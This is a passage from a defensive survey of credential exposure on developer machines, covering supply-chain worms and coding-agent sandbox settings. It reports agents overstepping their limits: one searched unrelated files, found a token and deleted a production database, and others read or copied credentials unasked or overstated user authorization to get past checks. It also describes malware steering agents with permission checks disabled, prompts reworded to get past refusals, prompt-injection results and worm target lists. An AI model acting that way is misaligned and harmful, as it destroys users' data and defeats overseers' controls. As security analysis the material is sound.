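In August, the security vendor Corgea (2026) gave a much larger estimate of about 434,000 build pipelines and more than 2,500 organizations exposed. The attackers did not necessarily collect usable secrets from each of them. Build servers install packages around the clock, so forty minutes was long enough to reach a great many of them.

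### From 189 locations to 469

Researchers can't repeat the November count for the 2026 worms, which encrypt stolen data so that only the attackers can read it. They can still read the list of places the malware searches. On May 12, 2026, a repository with the source code of a Shai-Hulud version appeared on GitHub, which made that list easy to examine. GitGuardian (2026) compared the published code with the version that infected keyv in August:

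| System | Locations in the May code | Locations in August |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 89 | 290 |
| macOS | 88 | 129 |
| Windows | 12 | 50 |
| Total | 189 | 469 |

The total overstates how much the worm searches for on any one computer, because it uses only the list for that computer's operating system, and `~/.aws/credentials` can appear in more than one list. On Maya's Mac the list grew by about half. On Linux it more than tripled, and the worm also began searching other users' home directories when it had the rights to do so. Owner-only permissions don't protect files from a program with administrator rights.

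The new entries are mainly for AI agents such as Codex, Cursor and Gemini, build systems such as Jenkins, smaller cloud providers such as Hetzner, and cryptocurrency wallets. The agents' login files have thus become a target within about a year of Codex's release.

Most of the older entries are files that command-line tools have used for years. Unit 42 lists shell histories, `.netrc`, kubeconfig files, Docker configurations, Git credentials and PyPI credentials among the August version's targets. OpenSourceMalware adds `.npmrc`, the files of GitHub's `gh`, both AWS files, Azure's token caches, and Google Cloud's credential databases and application default credentials. The attackers also look for Azure's old `accessTokens.json`. The *Unsecured Credentials* page in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, also mentions `azureProfile.json`.

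Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) found that the worm's May code runs `gh auth token`, so it can get a token that `gh` keeps in the keychain.

The worm also uses some credentials immediately. With an AWS login, it requests every secret it can read from two AWS storage services in 17 regions. With a kubeconfig, it looks for a bearer token and then reads the cluster's Secrets. Even a token that expires in an hour is useful to the worm, because these steps take only a few minutes.

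If the attackers' server is unreachable, the worm uploads the encrypted data to a new public GitHub repository. Anthropic's warning about approving all of github.com therefore describes a method that real malware uses.

### October 2026: hostage tokens and a late return

On October 7, 2026, someone pushed malicious files to the repository of tensorlake, an npm package for building AI applications. The change appeared under a maintainer's name, and a day later the project's own release process published the infected version. Write access to the repository was enough to publish, so the same could happen to Maya's `date-tidy` if her GitHub token leaks.

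The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes a PowerShell monitor that repeatedly checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner revoked the token, the monitor would run a command supplied by the attacker, probably a destructive one. A similar, earlier monitor in the code published in May checked the token every minute for 24 hours and by default deleted the user's home directory if GitHub rejected it. Unit 42 found an installer for such a monitor in the August version, but nothing in the program started it.

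Revoking a leaked token immediately, as is usually advised, is therefore dangerous if the malware is still running. It is safer to shut down the infected computer first and then revoke the token from another one. A long delay is also risky because the attacker can use the token until it is revoked.

In the other case from that month, attackers targeted the command-line tool that OVHcloud, a French hosting company, provides for managing its services. They replaced the program files in one release with software that stole secrets. Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, reports that they used a developer's GitHub account. Researchers traced the account's compromise to malware linked to GlassWorm, another family that targets developers, and dated it to March, about seven months earlier. That was a much longer wait than in the first case. If the attackers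 had kept a token from March, a 90-day limit on tokens would have made it useless by the end of June.

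## When agents themselves read and use stored credentials

Most of the past year's malware opened credential files with its own code. A coding agent can also open them, either because an attacker has steered it or because a login would help it finish a task. There seems to be no overall count of how often each happens, but one attack used both its own code and a coding agent on the same computers.

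### The Nx attack of August 2025

Nx is a JavaScript build tool with about four million npm downloads a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers began publishing eight malicious versions of it. According to Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025), the first appeared at 22:32 UTC, and npm removed the affected versions about four hours later. The attackers had obtained the project's npm token through a flaw in one of its GitHub workflows. Claude Code had probably written the flawed code, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025).

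The install script ran on macOS and Linux. Its own code collected the environment variables, the contents of `~/.npmrc` and the token that `gh auth token` prints. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with their permission checks switched off. As Snyk explains, the script asked the agents only to list the paths of interesting files. It then read those files itself and uploaded everything it had collected to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

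Two security companies that analyzed the uploads disagree about how common the agents were. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half of the victims had at least one of the three tools, most often Claude. About 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. GitGuardian (2025) found one of them on 33% of the machines. GitGuardian published its figure within two days of the attack, and the two samples differed.

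GitGuardian also found that only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware targeted an agent produced the list of files. It suggested that many agents had refused, and some did answer that they would not help collect credentials. But not all of the failures were refusals. Wiz found that almost a quarter of the Claude runs ended in a refusal, with similar behavior in Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, and fewer refusals from Gemini. Other runs failed for reasons such as an account without credit, an expired login or a warning that the user had never accepted. The attackers reworded their request several times during the attack, and the refusals changed with the wording.

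Even when the agents complied, they added little to the attack. Many searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz collected over 20,000 uploaded files from 225 users and found fewer than 100 different working secrets in them, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. The whole attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents' searches accounted for less than 5%. The rest came from code that searched specific, known locations.

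The GitHub tokens taken by the ordinary code also led to the most damage afterwards. Almost 90% of them still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories with the stolen data. The attackers used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, 2,399 of which contained secrets.

Wiz thinks using an agent makes malware more flexible and may help it avoid detection, but also gives it more ways to fail. The 2026 versions of Shai-Hulud rely on long fixed lists of locations, which suggests that their developers found a list more dependable than an agent. A list is enough to find credential files in their usual places, so an agent would be more useful for finding a password in a file that no list includes.

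### A token found during ordinary work

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026 without any attacker being involved. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company was using Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a private copy of the system for testing. When a login did not match, the agent searched unrelated files instead of stopping. It found an API token for the hosting service Railway and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data, which also deleted the volume's backups.

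Jer Crane, the company's founder, said the token was meant only to add and remove web domains. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, he says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete production volumes, and that his company would never have stored it if it had known. His account is the main one, and as Railway's customer he had reason to stress Railway's mistakes. The newest backup available was three months old.

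A press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the agent found the token by scanning the codebase. The token was therefore probably in a project file rather than the home directory, and a rule that hid `~/.aws` or `~/.config` would have made no difference. Either a token limited to web domains or a sandbox that blocked the connection to Railway would have prevented the deletion.

The closest cases in AI labs' system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, concern permission rather than stored secrets. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it could not verify, but less likely than earlier models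 to ignore an explicit limit. According to SecurityWeek, another Claude model in a security test used a password it found on an outside organization's system, believing the system was part of the exercise.

### Harmless tasks with a credential nearby

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents do this, which single incidents can't show. They used 500 harmless tasks, most of which contained no hostile text meant to deceive the agent. They ran four agents in containers without permission prompts and recorded every command and tool call. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed the system or read a sensitive file, such as `.bash_history`, without the task authorizing it.

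Thirty of the tasks tested whether agents gathered credentials they did not need:

| Agent | Overeager runs on these tasks | Number of runs implied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Codex CLI | 16.7% | 15 of 90 |
| OpenHands, an open-source agent | 10.0% | 6 of 60 |
| Gemini CLI | 9.3% | 14 of 150 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages because the researchers ran some agents with more models than others. Claude Code's figure matches a run with a single model, GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model. With so few runs, its true rate could be from about 14% to 44%. The table is decent evidence that agents sometimes seek credentials unasked, but a poor basis for ranking the agents.

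*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from largely the same team, confirms that the ranking is fragile. It ran 10,000 harmless tasks, and OpenHands was the most overeager agent overall, after being the least overeager in the first study. It also counted any file that an agent added or deleted unasked, and its software kept choosing the kinds of task that had already provoked bad behavior. The overall rate of 19.5% therefore shows how often the researchers could provoke overreach, and the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

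One task in the second study asked the agent to move an old database to a new design and reuse the existing configuration. The `.envrc` file in the project folder contained the live production login. All four agents opened it and copied the login into the new script, where a later commit could publish it. They should have referred to the environment variable by name. Opening the file was arguably part of reusing the configuration, so the copying is the clearer fault. Credential tasks also transferred best between agents, making up 12 of the 26 tasks that provoked at least 80% of the agent-model combinations that tried them.

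Telling the agent what it may touch helps, though it's unclear by how much. In the first study, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks twice, with and without a paragraph stating the limits. With Sonnet 4.6, the overeager share was 3.9% with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. When they also varied the tasks in other ways, the benefit shrank to about three percentage points for the two models they checked. If Maya tells her agent to use only the test database, she lowers the risk but should not count on the agent to obey.

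### Tests with planted instructions

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) describes prompt injection attacks on two code editors, Cursor and VS Code, with models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. The attacks succeeded in 41% to 83% of cases, depending on the editor and model. With Claude 4, the rate was 69% in Cursor and 52% in VS Code.

One planted instruction told the agent to look for AWS credentials stored on the computer. Three of the five combinations carried it out, and one of them searched the whole disk and then listed the contents of `~/.aws`. Of these tests, this one most resembles a developer using an agent on her laptop, but it is a single scenario and the models are more than a year old.

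*Your Harness is Not Secure* (2025) shows Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, searching `.bash_history` for passwords when the researchers asked it to, without any prompt injection. The agent reported a database login and an FTP login. Complying is not obviously wrong, since the request came from the user, who may have every right to look through her own history. But a model that agrees to this has little basis for refusing when someone else writes the request.

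In newer tests, strong models resisted credential theft better than cheap ones. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested instructions planted in the files that agents load at the start of a session, such as `CLAUDE.md`, and ran each attack ten times. The credential-stealing attack never succeeded against GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus, but it sometimes succeeded against GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku. Ten failures in a row are encouraging, but even an attack that works one time in four could fail that many times by chance.

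*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (November 2026) collected 43 real attacks hidden in text on GitHub and replayed them to five models with harmless imitation tools. Four of the models resisted. The smallest and fastest, gpt-5.6-luna, complied with eight attacks, or 19%. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet often finished the legitimate task and pointed out the injection. Most of the successful attacks were against agents that sort new bug reports. Companies tend to use small, fast models for this work because the agent runs on every report. The test allowed each model only one response, so it could not show what happens later in a longer attack.

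Agents on build servers raise the same problem. *GitInject* (2026) tested attacks on agents in GitHub Actions and confirmed that five of ten attempts to get credentials succeeded. Each combination of attack and model was run five times and succeeded either every time or never. A text that works on a model once may therefore work every time. These secrets belonged to build jobs, so the result is weak evidence about files in a home directory.

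### How far to rely on a refusal

Refusals stop some thefts, and the best models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single injection attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5% to 6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted each one to the earlier failures. Anthropic also says that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result on that benchmark up to then. An attacker who gets one try at one developer has little chance of success, but a malicious package or web page can reach thousands of developers, and its author can practice in advance.

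The low rates also depend on the request looking like an attack. In Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee, the request looked ordinary, and Claude almost always sent out the AWS credentials. In the *Bad Memory* tests, GPT-5.5 never gave up a credential, but it always followed another planted instruction, to recommend a particular payment card. Listing files for the Nx malware also looked harmless, and fewer than a quarter of the Claude runs ended in a refusal.

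An agent can't be expected to refuse an action that it treats as helpful. The PocketOS agent was working on its user's task, and nothing it read was hostile. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. That would be a big improvement for anyone who used to approve everything, but it still lets about one in six through, and a single overeager action deleted PocketOS's database.

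None of these tests measures how often an agent opens `~/.aws/credentials` on a normal working day. An agent that reads the file and does nothing with it leaves no damage for anyone to report.

The Nx attack also ran into a protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. By default, Gemini CLI limited its file tools to the project folder. Wiz found that this limit defeated almost a quarter of the Gemini runs, even though the malware had turned off the permission checks. About the same share of Claude runs ended in a refusal, but rewording the request would not have changed the effect of Gemini's folder limit.

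## 2026: coding agents gain limits on reading

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added limits on which files an agent's commands can read. These resemble Gemini CLI's folder limit but are stronger because the operating system enforces them. Most take effect only after the user writes a rule or changes a setting. As of the end of the year, a default installation of Claude Code or Codex still lets commands read most of the files in this survey.

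### Codex in February: readable folders and a Windows list

In February 2026, OpenAI let users choose which parts of the disk Codex's commands may read. The same month, it added a list of folders that the Windows sandbox blocks those commands from reading.

What a folder list can protect depends on where each tool saves its login. On Windows some tools have a folder of their own in the user's profile, the Windows counterpart of the home directory. Others leave a single file there, or use the application data folder, `AppData`:

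| Login | Location on Windows | Does a list of folders in the profile cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | `.aws` folder | Yes, if the list names it |
| Azure | `.azure` folder | Yes, if the list names it |
| Kubernetes | `.kube` folder | Yes, if the list names it |
| Docker | `.docker` folder | Yes, if the list names it |
| npm | `.npmrc`, a single file | No |
| PyPI | `.pypirc`, a single file | No |
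| Git's `store` helper | `.git-credentials`, a single file | No |
| curl and Git | `_netrc`, a single file | No |
| gcloud | `AppData\Roaming\gcloud` | Only with an entry inside `AppData` |
| PowerShell history | A folder deep inside `AppData\Roaming` | Only with an entry inside `AppData` |

Blocking `.npm`, npm's cache folder, doesn't block the similarly named `.npmrc` next to it. Blocking `.config` hides gcloud's login on Linux and macOS but not on Windows, where gcloud stores it elsewhere. Some tokens that can publish a package or push code are in individual files, so a user who blocks only folders leaves some of the most damaging logins readable.

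### Permission profiles in Codex

By July 2026 Codex had a more general control called permission profiles, which OpenAI still labelled a beta. A profile is a named set of rules for files and network access. Each path in it gets `read`, `write` or `deny`, and `deny` blocks both reading and writing. A rule for a narrower path overrides one for a broader path. If two rules name the same path, `deny` takes precedence.

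Suppose Maya works on a Rust project and wants commands to see as little of her home directory as possible. She could write this profile in Codex's configuration file:

```
default_permissions = "shop"

[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/.rustup" = "read"
"~/.cargo" = "read"
"~/.cargo/credentials.toml" = "deny"
```

The profile starts from `:workspace`, a built-in profile that allows writing in the project. The `:root` line denies access to the whole disk, and `:minimal` restores access to the system folders that common tools need, such as `/usr/bin`. Codex decides which folders those are. The next two lines make the Rust tools readable, and the last hides the token for publishing Rust packages, which is in one of the folders those two lines open.

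A command run under this profile can't open `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.netrc` or her shell history, even though the profile doesn't name them. The profile also blocks access to the saved login of a tool she installs next month, which a list of denied paths would miss. However, a build that needs another folder in her home directory will fail until she adds that folder to the profile.

Such a profile needs the `:root` line, because a profile that only extends `:workspace` apparently keeps its broad read access. OpenAI's example for limiting Codex to the project denies the root explicitly. Profiles also don't combine with the older sandbox modes. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains a `sandbox_mode` line, such as one left over from 2025, or if Maya starts Codex with the `--sandbox` option, Codex uses the older setting and her deny rules have no effect.

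In Codex, a pattern rule such as `"**/*.env" = "deny"` hides files with matching names anywhere in the project. On Linux and Windows, Codex finds the matches before the sandbox starts and may need a limit on how many folders deep it looks. With a limit of three, an `.env` file more than three folders deep would probably stay readable.

When the operating system can't enforce a profile, Codex refuses to run the command, while Claude Code by default runs it unsandboxed. Codex can run into this problem in the weaker of its two Windows sandbox modes, which can't handle every mixture of readable and hidden paths.

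A company's administrator can set a list of profiles that staff may use. Codex then rejects all others, including built-in ones that OpenAI adds later.

### Deny and re-allow paths in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox has had a `denyRead` list since its release in October 2025. By May 2026 it also had `allowRead`, which reopens a path inside a denied folder, so users could hide everything except what they needed:

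```
"sandbox": {
  "enabled": true,
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["~/"],
    "allowRead": [".", "~/.gitconfig"]
  }
}
```

The first list hides the home directory. The second restores access to the project directory, written as a dot, and to the file with Maya's name and email address, which Git needs for a commit.

The dot stands for the project folder in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, but in Maya's personal settings it stands for `~/.claude`, so the project itself would stay hidden.

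Restoring read access to the project folder also makes its `.env` files readable. Arrange Act Assert warned about this in June and advised denying those files by name in the same block. According to Anthropic's May manual, that advice would not have worked, because `allowRead` took precedence over `denyRead`. By October Anthropic had changed the rule so that the narrower path takes precedence. A denied `./.env` now stays unreadable inside an allowed project, much as in Codex.

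Claude Code combines these lists from all the settings files it loads, including the project's, so a hostile repository could add `~/.aws/credentials` to `allowRead`. Under the narrower-path rule, that entry would override Maya's rule for her whole home directory. On September 29 Anthropic stopped project settings from reopening paths that an administrator had denied or loosening a sandbox that an administrator requires. A developer working alone can get much of the same protection by starting Claude Code with a `--settings` file that turns off retries outside the sandbox, which also makes Claude Code treat the sandbox as required.

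### A setting for credentials

In late June 2026, Claude Code added a separate setting, `sandbox.credentials`, that blocks sandboxed commands from reading credential files and secret environment variables, according to the release notes reproduced in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.187*. Anthropic dates the releases around that version to June 22–26.

Each entry names a file or an environment variable and a mode. In `deny` mode, a file becomes unreadable, just as with `denyRead`, and Claude Code removes a denied variable before each sandboxed command starts. File rules alone don't stop commands from receiving tokens that a shell startup file has put in variables.

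These entries are also harder to undo than `denyRead`. A settings file can add entries but can't remove those added by another file, so a hostile project can't cancel Maya's. She should keep them in her personal settings, because Claude Code doesn't apply a project's entries if someone starts it without the project's settings.

The setting starts empty, so a user who knows about `~/.aws` but has forgotten `~/.git-credentials` protects only the first.

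The `sandbox.filesystem.disabled` setting, added in July, turns off the file rules but keeps the network limits, so commands can read and write the whole disk. Ishikawa (2026) tried it in *Claude Code v2.1.215 to v2.1.216 Major Updates*. It suits people who only want to limit where commands connect. When it is on, commands can read denied files again, but denied environment variables stay hidden. A project's settings can't turn it on.

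### How masking works

Blocking access to a credential also breaks the tools that need it. Masking is meant to avoid this by giving commands a placeholder, while a proxy outside the sandbox puts the real secret into approved requests.

Suppose Maya keeps a GitHub token in the variable `GH_TOKEN` and wants the agent to use GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`. She sets the variable to `mask`, names `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive the real token, adds that host to the sandbox's allowed domains, and turns on a proxy setting called `network.tlsTerminate`. A request then goes through these steps:

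1. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and puts it in `GH_TOKEN` for every sandboxed command.
2. The agent runs `gh`, which takes the placeholder for a token and puts it in a request to GitHub.
3. The sandbox has no direct route to the network, so the request goes to the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, sees that it is going to `api.github.com`, and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
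5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which treats it as Maya's.

The fourth step requires `network.tlsTerminate`. The proxy normally can't see the contents of an encrypted request. To change them, it has to end the encrypted connection itself and open a second one to GitHub. If Maya forgets the setting, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects it, so her work stops but no credentials leak.

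A script that prints `GH_TOKEN` or sends it to another server exposes only the placeholder. The real token never reaches the model or the session log.

If Maya leaves out the list of hosts, the proxy inserts the token into requests to every allowed domain. If an attacker controls a server on one of those domains, a malicious script could send the placeholder there, and the proxy would replace it with the real token. Claude Code ignores `mask` entries in a project's settings because a hostile repository could name its own server there and get the token the same way.

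Anthropic writes that the proxy substitutes the value "inside request contents", which could mean the headers alone or the body as well. If the body is included, a script could publish a text snippet containing the placeholder on GitHub, and the published snippet might contain the real token.

Even without such a trick, a hostile script in the sandbox can still use the token, for instance to delete a branch through `api.github.com`.

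Masking also works only for tools that use the proxy. Most database drivers don't use it and can't connect from inside the sandbox. If Maya runs her database client outside the sandbox to get around this, the client receives the real password.

### Why the proxy signs AWS requests again

With `gh`, the secret is part of the request, so the proxy can find the placeholder and replace it. An AWS request contains only a signature, which the client calculates from the secret key:

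```
signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date), region), service), "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, summary of the request)
```

HMAC mixes a key with a text to produce a fixed-length value, and nobody can work back from that value to the key. The summary includes the time and a hash of the request's method, address, chosen headers and usually its body. AWS has its own copy of the secret, so it repeats the calculation and accepts the request if the two signatures match.

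If Maya masks her secret key, the `aws` tool signs the request with the placeholder, which makes the signature invalid. The proxy has to replace it with a new signature calculated from the real key. It can't just swap the real key in for the placeholder, because the placeholder doesn't appear in the request.

To do that, the proxy has to detect that the request uses a masked key. It looks for the placeholder of the access key ID, which the request contains in plain text. Maya therefore has to mask both `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`. If she masks only the secret, the proxy finds no placeholder and forwards the request unchanged, and AWS rejects it.

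Claude Code resumed signing AWS requests in version 2.1.221. It treats the two AWS key variables and any session token as a single credential when they have their usual names. Since version 2.1.224, users can also group variables that have other names.

The proxy can't re-sign some requests, including streaming uploads and presigned URLs, which are links that contain a signature and let anyone who has them download a file for a limited time. It blocks these requests if the client signed them with a placeholder, so a developer whose agent uploads large files to AWS may have to run that step outside the sandbox.

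### Masked files on Linux and macOS

Version 2.1.221 also extended masking from variables to files. It came out between July 21, when Ishikawa reviewed version 2.1.216, and August 25, the release date of version 2.1.246 (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates*).

On Linux, a sandboxed command that opens a masked file reads a copy with a placeholder in place of the secret. On macOS, the command can't open the file, probably because Seatbelt can only allow or refuse a read, while bubblewrap can show a command a different file under the same name. Masking a file on a Mac therefore has the same effect as denying it, and any tool that needs the file stops working inside the sandbox. Masking variables works on both systems.

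Anthropic's example for Linux is `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`. The user gives a pattern matching the token, so `gh` can still read the host and user name. Without a pattern, Claude Code replaces the whole file with one placeholder, which suits a file that contains only a key.

If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default silently skips the entry, and commands on Linux can read the real file. A small change in the file's layout after an update could cause this. Anthropic suggests testing the mask by having the agent run `cat` on the file. The test is especially useful for `hosts.yml`, because `gh` may write the same token there twice.

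Masking applies to one file at a time. If a user tries to mask a folder, a file larger than 8 MiB, or a file that isn't plain text, Claude Code denies access to it instead.

### What a deny rule breaks

The table shows what Maya loses inside Claude Code's sandbox if she denies access to each file, and whether masking on Linux could avoid the loss. Anthropic documents masking for `gh` and AWS variables. The other answers in the last column are inferred from how each tool uses its secret and still need testing.

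| File | What stops working | Would masking the file help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell history | Nothing that a build or test needs | No need |
| `.netrc` | Logins by curl, Git, Go and Python scripts | Uncertain |
| `.git-credentials` | Git over HTTPS with private repositories | Uncertain |
| `gh`'s `hosts.yml` | `gh` | Yes |
| `.npmrc` | Private packages, publishing, and any other settings in the file | Probably |
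| `.pypirc` | Uploads with Twine | Uncertain |
| `~/.aws` | `aws`, and `kubectl` for Amazon's clusters | Masked variables are the documented way |
| gcloud's folder | `gcloud`, and programs that use its second login | Only partly |
| `~/.azure` | `az` | Unlikely |
| `~/.kube/config` | `kubectl` | Unlikely |
| Docker's `config.json` | Nothing, since Docker doesn't run in this sandbox | No need |

The rows marked uncertain are uncertain because Git, Twine and curl usually send a user name and password together, encoded in base64. The encoding changes the placeholder, so the proxy can replace it only if it decodes the login first. npm sends its token unencoded, so masking is more likely to work there.

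gcloud's main login is in a database file, which isn't plain text, so Claude Code would deny it. The second login, `application_default_credentials.json`, is text. Maya could mask the refresh token in it, but Google would answer with a real access token that works for an hour, and the sandboxed program would receive it. That is still better than losing the refresh token. Azure's token cache raises the same problem, and `az` would also need to write new tokens to a file that the sandbox protects from changes.

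Masking isn't useful for private keys, such as a client certificate's key in a kubeconfig or a Google service account key, because they are used to create signatures and are never sent in a request. AWS presents the same problem, but Claude Code's proxy can re-sign requests only for AWS. Masking a bearer token in a kubeconfig is difficult for a different reason. `kubectl` normally trusts only the certificate authority named in the file, and a proxy that decrypts the traffic would present a certificate from a different authority.

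Maya can block the agent from reading her shell history without noticing any difference. The same is true of `.pypirc` unless the agent publishes packages. Blocking `.npmrc` causes problems only if she installs private packages or keeps other settings in the file. In that case she can move the token out of the file and mask it as a variable, which also works on a Mac.

A deny rule also doesn't stop a tool that runs outside the sandbox from reading the file. If Maya has excluded `gh` from the sandbox on her Mac, as Anthropic suggests when it fails there, `gh` can still read `hosts.yml` despite her deny rule.

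### Claude Code's own Read tool

The sandbox covers only shell commands, so its deny rules don't apply to Claude's built-in Read tool. To stop that tool from reading credential files, Maya needs a permission rule, such as `Read(~/.aws/**)` in the list of denied actions.

According to Anthropic, such a rule also covers Claude's search tools on a best-effort basis, files that the user mentions in a prompt, and common shell commands such as `cat` and `head` that name the file. Claude Code adds the path to the sandbox's rules too. If the sandbox is off, the rule doesn't stop a Python script from opening the file.

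In September Anthropic added a broader setting, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`. With it on, the built-in file tools reject any path outside the project and other folders the user has added, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Sandboxed commands also lose access to the home directory, with some exceptions. Anthropic says Claude Code also asks for permission before it runs a recognized file-reading command on an outside path or retries a command outside the sandbox, even in modes that normally don't ask.

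The three kinds of rule compare as follows when something tries to read `~/.aws/credentials`:

| Rule | Any sandboxed command | `cat`, sandbox off | Python script, sandbox off | Read tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `denyRead`, or a `deny` entry in `sandbox.credentials` | Blocked | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| `Read(~/.aws/**)` as a deny rule | Blocked | Blocked | Not covered | Blocked |
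| `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Blocked | Asks the user | Not covered | Blocked |

No setting covers the Python script while the sandbox is off, and a malicious package is much more like that script than like `cat`.

Retries outside the sandbox can have the same result. The user decides whether to allow a retry in Manual mode, and a classifier decides in auto mode. In the mode that skips prompts, nobody decides unless the September switch is on. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries.

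Since October 1, plugins called mods can change how Claude Code behaves, including how it answers permission checks. If a machine has no managed settings and the developer isn't logged in to a Team or Enterprise account, a mod the developer installs can approve a read that their own deny rule would block.

### The defaults in December 2026

A new installation of Claude Code has none of these rules. The October manual describes the sandbox as off by default, and the changelog lists no change to this default through November 10. The University of Vermont warns its staff that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured.

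Permission prompts have also become less of a barrier. Since September 28, interactive sessions have started in auto mode by default, so a classifier reviews most actions. Anthropic partly offset this with two other changes. Since September 1, Claude Code in auto mode has asked once before first reading a file outside the project, and the user can choose to block such reads from then on. Later that month, Anthropic extended the classifier's review to read-only shell commands in sessions where the review runs on its servers. However, a classifier reviewing `npm test` can't detect that a script several packages down opens `~/.npmrc`.

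| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Can commands read credential files in the home directory? | Yes | Yes, apart from the folders on the Windows list |
| Network for commands | Open while the sandbox is off | Off |
| What the user must do to hide the home directory | Turn on the sandbox and one more setting | Write and select a permission profile |
| Can a command use a secret without seeing it? | Yes, with masking | Not through a permission profile |
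| Evidence | Manual from October, changelog to November 10 | Manual from July |

Codex's default is safer, mostly because it blocks network access. When OpenAI published the July manual, the default read access had barely changed since 2025, because Codex still used the older sandbox modes unless a user or administrator chose a profile.

In Claude Code, Maya can hide her home directory by turning on the sandbox and `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` in her personal settings. If she needs a single tool's login inside the sandbox, she can mask it as a variable. She should also avoid `allowNestedUserNamespaces`, a Linux option Anthropic added on October 20 to let browsers and some container tools run in the sandbox, because commands can use it to get around the file rules.
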